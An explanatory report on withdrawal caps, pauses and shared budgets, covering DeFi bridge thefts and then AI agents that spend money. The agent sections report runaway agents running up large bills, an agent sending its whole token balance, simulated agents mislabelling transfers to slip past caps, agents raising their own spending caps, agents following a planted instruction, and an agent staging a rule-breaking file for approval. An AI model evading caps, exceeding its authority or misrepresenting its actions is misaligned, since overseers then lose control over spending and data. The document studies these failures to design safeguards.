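One of the attacks was on KelpDAO, which lost $292 million in April 2026. Its bridge needed only one verifier's approval to release tokens, and the attacker fed that verifier false data. In the model, the rate limit and the stop reduce this loss to $1.04 million. According to *Bottlenecked* (2026), the first freezes at lending services came about 85 minutes after the bridge released KelpDAO's tokens, called rsETH. If the stop had also taken 85 minutes, the modeled loss would have risen to only $1.06 million.

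The one-hour assumption matters more for the 2022 Ronin theft. If the thieves had drawn on the allowance for six days, they could have taken $7 million, still about 1 percent of the actual loss. Honest users would probably have complained about refused withdrawals long before then.

The model counts only stolen money, so it leaves out the delays that a $1 million allowance would cause for honest customers of a large bridge. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their top grade to any limit that lets out at most 5 percent of a bridge's holdings in 24 hours. A bridge holding $600 million could meet that standard with an allowance of $15 million that refills at $15 million a day. A thief could then take about $15.6 million in the first hour.

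The limit must also cover every way the bridge's contracts can move money. In nine of the attacks the model contained, the thieves took money directly from users who had given those contracts standing permission to spend it. A cap on the bridge's ordinary transfers would not have covered these thefts.

### Stolen keys

A thief who controls a contract's administrator key can often replace the contract's code and so remove any cap. Ten of the 72 attacks used a stolen or misused administrator key, six of them since the start of 2025. At DIMO, one of the services attacked in 2025, the thief drained the funds 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade. In four of the seven attacks with known timing, the theft followed such a change within an hour.

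Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend a 48-hour delay on all such changes, so that defenders have time to cancel them. They also advise keeping the keys that can stop a bridge separate from those that can move its assets.

Thieves can also get around a freeze that doesn't block every way of moving tokens. After the Balancer theft, the blockchain Sonic froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours. But the freeze blocked only direct transfers, and the attacker used signed permissions to move the tokens through another address. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that 78.5 percent of the funds were lost.

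### Honest users and false triggers

A withdrawal cap can also delay honest users during a panic. Suppose a service holds $100 million and allows $5 million in withdrawals each day. If depositors with $40 million want to leave, the last of them will wait eight days. Anyone who expects this delay has a reason to withdraw early, much as traders have a reason to sell before a market-wide halt.

ERC-7265's designers replied that false alarms would be rare. According to ForkLog, their analysis found that daily outflows reach 25 to 40 percent of a service's funds only in a hack. A threshold that high would seldom block legitimate withdrawals, but it would let a thief take a quarter of the funds before the breaker triggered. A thief who took just under 25 percent of the remaining funds each day would have more than two-thirds of the original amount after four days.

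Attackers may also trigger a breaker deliberately. In an audit finding titled *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, Zellic warned that anyone with enough capital could withdraw a large sum, trip the breaker and lock other users' funds until an administrator stepped in. The attacker would get their own money back when the halt ended, so they would mainly lose fees and time. A refilling allowance avoids a complete halt, but a large depositor could still use it up every day.

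### Who should be able to pause?

Many DeFi users object to pause functions because they don't want anyone to have power over their money. Someone who stole a pause key could also freeze everyone's funds or lift a freeze meant to stop a thief. The lending system MakerDAO has retired its emergency shutdown, and Elem and Talmon say such mechanisms are hard to maintain partly because someone could trigger them maliciously.

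They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of these, an emergency control could in theory have helped, but people used one in only 130. For 52 cases, they could verify how long containment took. The last column below applies the $1 million allowance to those times:

| Who acts | Cases | Typical time to contain | Most a thief could take under the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | $1.02 million |
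| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | $1.04 to $1.06 million |
| A vote | 5 | Days to weeks | $8 million after seven days |

If withdrawals aren't capped, even a pause within 30 minutes comes too late to stop a theft that takes place in one transaction. A cap limits how much can be taken before the pause, so a service gives up little protection by letting a council order the pause instead of a few key holders, and a council is easier to hold to account.

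Even a slow decision can recover stolen money once it is frozen. When thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025, the computers that run Sui stopped processing transactions from two of the thieves' addresses, which froze $162 million. Holders of 90.9 percent of the voting stake then approved returning it. The other $58 million could no longer be frozen by the time the addresses were blocked.

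Elem and Talmon favour councils with narrow powers that need regular renewal. They also argue that a pause function should expire only after a contract has met security milestones, such as a long period in which outside researchers find no critical flaws. Balancer's pause function had expired on a fixed date. At StakeWise, another DeFi service, an emergency group recovered $20.7 million from the Balancer theft. The team then started a user vote on whether to give up the powers used in the recovery.

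## Do caps hold for AI agents that spend and act on their own?

An AI agent spends money every time it calls its language model, and many agents can also rent servers, buy goods or send payments. An agent chooses each step as it runs, and it may retry a failed step thousands of times. The gates and ledgers from earlier sections still work on agents, but according to published accounts, the agents that caused the losses described below had no such gate.

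### Limits in frameworks, at model providers and in the cloud

Developers usually build an agent with a framework, a software library that calls the model, runs its tools and repeats until the task is done. Ye and Tan (2026), arguing for their own framework in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight major ones, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight can stop an agent after a set number of steps or a set time, and seven fully support token limits, but none has a built-in budget in money. This gap matters because a limit on steps caps the total cost only if each step's cost is also limited. And if the limit covers only one run, a scheduler that starts the agent 100 times allows 100 times as many steps.

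Model providers offer spending limits, but some settings only send a warning. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a guide based on the providers' documentation, explains that OpenAI's spend alerts only notify a team when the month's usage reaches a threshold. To stop requests, someone must also switch on a project's hard limit, which makes requests fail once tracked spending reaches the cap. Anthropic lets an organisation set a monthly cap and lower caps for individual workspaces, and refuses requests once a cap is reached. The default workspace can't have its own cap, so an agent running there can use up the whole organisation's allowance.

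An agent that spends $800 a minute uses up a $3,000 monthly cap in under four minutes, and every other agent in the project then has to wait until the next month or until someone raises the cap. Any delay in tracking lets spending exceed the cap, as with a circuit breaker. Guildwise HQ recommends separate caps for agents with different jobs. It also advises developers to make an agent save its work, stop and notify a named person when it reaches a cap, because an agent that treats the refusal as a temporary fault will keep retrying.

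Unit errors can also affect these caps. Anthropic's programming interface takes cap amounts in cents, so 50000 means $500. An engineer who enters 500 for $500 sets a $5 cap. This mistake is safer than the Citigroup trader's because it makes the cap too low.

Cloud budgets can react even later. InfoQ (2026) warns that they work "at invoice time", after the agent has acted. It traces one five-figure loss to a single credential that let its holder start any kind of server, with no spending limit. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, using short-lived credentials, and blocking expensive types of server. Blocking expensive servers lowers the cost of each step (w in the earlier n·w calculation), but an agent could still start many cheap ones.

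### Payment mandates and separate accounts

Some payment protocols for agents use *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who won't be present for a purchase can sign an "intent mandate" beforehand that sets conditions such as a price limit. The signature lets others verify that the user agreed to those conditions.

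A mandate doesn't automatically cap an agent's total spending. If a user signs ten mandates of $200 each, the agent may spend up to $2,000. If the agent can use one mandate at several shops, somebody has to record what it has already spent under it, as with any shared cap.

Retail trading platforms more often rely on separate accounts. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of five platforms that let customers use AI trading agents. At Robinhood, the agent trades from its own account, which the customer funds separately. Coinbase also isolates the agent's money and lets the customer limit the agent's capital and the size of each trade. An agent that can't borrow or bring in other money can't lose more than its account holds. On all five platforms, the customer bears the risk of the agent's investment decisions.

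### Two runaway bills

A financial company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the size of the bill, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the details.

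No attacker was involved. An hourly spending report would have arrived after the money was spent. The calls cost about $3.30 each, so a gate with a $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds at the average pace.

A spending cap would have limited only part of the harm. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. Even 150 attempts could have included damaging ones. Churchill argues that such an agent should only propose corrections, and a person or a second check should apply them.

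Ye and Tan relay a slower case from late 2025. Four agents were working together on research when two of them began asking each other for clarification in a loop. They ran for eleven days before the team received a $47,000 bill. Lotfi and Karim call this kind of failure "denial-of-wallet" and point out that each agent's own actions may be legitimate.

The two bills were similar, but the research agents spent only about $4,300 a day. If the spending was steady, an alert at $1,000 would have gone out within six hours, and someone who read it the next morning could have saved more than $40,000. Only an automatic stop would have been fast enough for the accounting agent.

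### The $300 gift

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in crypto tokens but sent all the tokens of that kind it held. Its builder, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. Later, a software error made the agent's conversation unusable, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old messages and resumed sending tokens to people who begged for money, but it didn't realize that it still owned the tokens it had been given. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed that it had just bought the whole balance.

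Estimates of the loss vary. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, while the OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. The agent's own figure was about $250,000, according to Finder. The recipient made only about $40,000, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, because there weren't enough buyers for that many tokens at the quoted price. A dollar cap on such an asset therefore needs a rule for valuing it.

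According to Pash's first-hand account, the agent interpreted the request correctly but was wrong about its own balance. This account is more specific and more convincing than those of the OECD and Finder, which both describe the error as a misread request.

In this case a local check, such as a $500 limit on each gift, would have been enough to block the transfer, which was about 1,500 times the intended size. Putting only $50,000 in the wallet didn't cap the loss, because the strangers' gift had raised the balance to roughly ten times that. A cap on net loss since the start might not have triggered either, because fees from trading in the token kept flowing into the wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

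### Fifty purchasing agents with one limit

A company can also lose too much even when each agent's own limit works. Mohammadi's study of the "irreversibility budget", done at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per order and has a limit on how often it can order. The company is willing to risk $250,000 per trading day. This limit counts only the money the company couldn't recover after an order, which averages a quarter of the order's value.

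The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, a warning about rising prices makes every agent 100 times as likely to place an order. The agents propose an average of about 125 orders during those 50 steps and 24 during the rest of the day.

Every order passed its local checks, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. Its exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit, or about $600,000. The study then added a gate that charged each order to a shared budget before the order went out. With the gate, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit.

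| Control | Average exposure, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Local checks, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Local checks, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Local checks, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Shared budget, any number of agents | About 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker, instant data | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, data 50 steps late | 2.2 |

With local checks alone, exposure grows in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit. The figure of 48 is partly due to the limit staying at $250,000 while the number of agents rose to 1,000. A company with that many agents would probably accept more risk, but it would need a shared control to enforce whatever limit it chose.

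The circuit breaker halted all the agents once the observed loss reached the limit. When its data arrived 50 steps late, it did little better than no shared control, because the whole burst lasted only 50 steps. A lower threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the burst alone added about $500,000 of exposure, twice the limit, before a breaker with that delay could react.

The study also tested an attacker who splits one $1.5 million transfer into many small payments. Local checks let the full $1.5 million through. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how many payments the attacker used, because the charge against the budget depends only on the amount at risk.

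### Reserve, confirm and cancel

The shared budget works through the reservations described earlier. Suppose an agent wants to order $20,000 of parts:

1. **Reserve.** The gate calculates a charge for the order, here $10,400. If the charge fits, the gate sets it aside in the agent's, the workflow's and the company's budgets at once.
2. **Confirm.** When the order goes through, the gate moves the charge from "reserved" to "committed". Confirming twice must have no further effect, or a duplicate message would count the order twice.
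3. **Cancel.** If the agent drops the order, the gate releases the charge.

An agent that is comparing two suppliers can reserve money for both, then confirm one order and cancel the other.

The charge is 52 percent of the order because the company loses no more than that on 95 percent of orders. The average loss is 25 percent, so when the budget is fully used, average exposure is 0.25 / 0.52, or about 48 percent of the limit.

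The ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge on one computer that kept everything in memory. A ledger in real use would be slower because it would have to save every change and coordinate with other machines. The simulation didn't include refunds, so it probably overstates how much work the budget blocks.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi also tested what happens if the charges don't match the real risk.

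When charges were set at half their correct level, the company exceeded its limit in 32 percent of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed a problem. Charges four times too high let only 5 percent of the proposed value go ahead. Staff would soon notice that loss, so it is safer to set charges too high than too low.

Caps can also fail when payments are mislabelled. A refundable payment puts less money at risk than a final one, so the ledger can count less of it against the cap. When the labels were right, this let through 1.8 times as much value as counting every payment in full. But when dishonest agents labelled final transfers as refundable, about $1 million got through, and 77 percent of runs exceeded the limit. The gate should therefore determine the label itself, from the tool and the type of request, and count any action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply.

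The hardest problem is that many orders can lose money for the same reason. The study simulated a burst in which the share of money the company could recover dropped from 75 to 25 percent, which raised the average loss to 75 percent of an order's value, well above the 52 percent charge. The company exceeded its limit in 59 percent of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the gate reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

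Shared causes appear to be common. The study examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. When AgentDojo agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, on average 84 percent took the same outside action. So agents' actions can be closely linked, but the recordings don't show whether the resulting losses would be too.

### How much useful work does a budget block?

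In the simulation, a shared budget equal to the company's limit let through all routine orders before the burst but only 14 percent of the burst. Some of the blocked orders may have been good, since buying before a price rise can make sense. Once the budget was gone, routine orders also had to wait until it refilled.

A larger budget blocks less but weakens the protection. Average exposure is about 0.48 of the budget, so a budget of twice the limit brings average exposure to about 0.96 of the limit. With that budget, the company exceeded the limit in up to a third of runs.

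Dividing the budget worked better. When a faulty workflow and a healthy one drew on the same budget, the healthy one completed only 48 percent of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of the total budget raised the healthy workflow's completion rate to 89 percent. After the burst, letting staff approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93 percent of later work but added $75,000 of exposure, which staff had knowingly accepted.

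An agent can also stay within its budget and produce nothing. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, treat this as a separate failure. If an agent has produced nothing, their gate increasingly restricts it to actions that save a draft or partial result as spending rises. In their evaluation, no run used up its budget without producing something, and agents completed 86.9 percent of their tasks.

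### Four experiments with Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan tested limits on real language models. Their "contract" specifies an agent's task, its tools, the number of tokens, calls and rounds it may use, how long it may run, and what counts as success. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives to other agents must fit within its own, as in the conservation rule for shared caps.

| Experiment | What Ye and Tan compared | Result |
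|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | Agents with and without a contract | 90% fewer tokens with one; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research reports | Teams of three agents with and without a contract | No team handed out more than its budget |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three settings for time and reasoning effort | 70%, 76% and 86% solved, from least to most effort |
| 24 crisis messages | Agents with and without a quality target and round limit | 23% fewer tokens with them; similar quality |

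In the programming experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for changes. Agents with a contract could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much was left. The others had no token limit and up to six rounds. Agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the others. They solved 37 of the 70 problems, while the others solved 42. That difference could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

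The token cap doesn't explain the saving. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have made the spread in token use far larger than Ye and Tan report, so no run came close to the cap. The saving must have come from the other limits, the information in the prompts, or both. The experiment changed these together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

In the research experiment, which did test a cap, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. No team handed out more than its budget, but an agent could still use more than it was given. Contracts also made the quality of the reports much more even, though mostly because one team without a contract failed badly.

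In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, but it finished when it had a contract. A limit on rounds can therefore help an agent finish a task as well as save money. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models from 2025, and the savings may differ for newer models.

### Limits in a prompt and overruns in a single call

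Telling an agent its budget in a prompt can help it plan, but the limit holds only if the model follows it. Ye and Tan cite research on "token elasticity", which found that models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight. An external monitor counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit, whether or not the model follows the prompt.

A monitor that checks only between calls can still detect an overrun too late, because the final token count arrives when a call ends. The monitor can then refuse the next call but can't undo the one that exceeded the cap. The tracker in the section on shared caps had the same weakness.

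The remedy is again to reserve, before each call starts, the most it could use. Most model providers let the caller set a maximum length for the reply, but as Khan warned, that maximum may not cover hidden reasoning.

### Can people approve a total?

Many agents ask a person to approve important actions. The approval prompt usually shows only the next action, so the person may not realise the combined effect of that action and earlier ones.

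*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

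Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke a rule:

| What the screen showed | Rule-breaking requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
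| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the requests they should have refused. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain: after adjustment, it lowered wrong approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Results could be worse in real use, where nearly every request is legitimate and approval can become a habit, as with Citigroup's pop-up warnings.

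An automatic gate did better in a separate test without people. It tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rule. With one agent, the gate cut the runs in which a forbidden action went through from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Pandey and colleagues' guard on calendar disclosures, described earlier, also relied on keeping a history.

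The volunteers had to judge a sequence of steps, not a sum of money, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice small payments adding up. An approval screen could show that a payment brings the day's total to $240,000 of the $250,000 cap. That seems likely to help, but the study didn't test it.

People are also too slow to approve every action. Reviewing the accounting agent's 15,000 calls at 33 seconds each would have taken about 138 hours. Guildwise HQ suggests asking for approval only when a task's estimated cost exceeds a threshold, and also setting a hard cap. The cap is needed because an agent could run any number of tasks that each fall just below the threshold.

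### Who can raise the cap?

Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* that researchers have found agents can sometimes raise their own spending caps. The system therefore has to prevent agents from gaining the authority to change a cap. In Mohammadi's design, even staff leave the budget unchanged when they approve extra spending. They create a separate, recorded allowance for it, so the original limit still applies to everything else the agents do.
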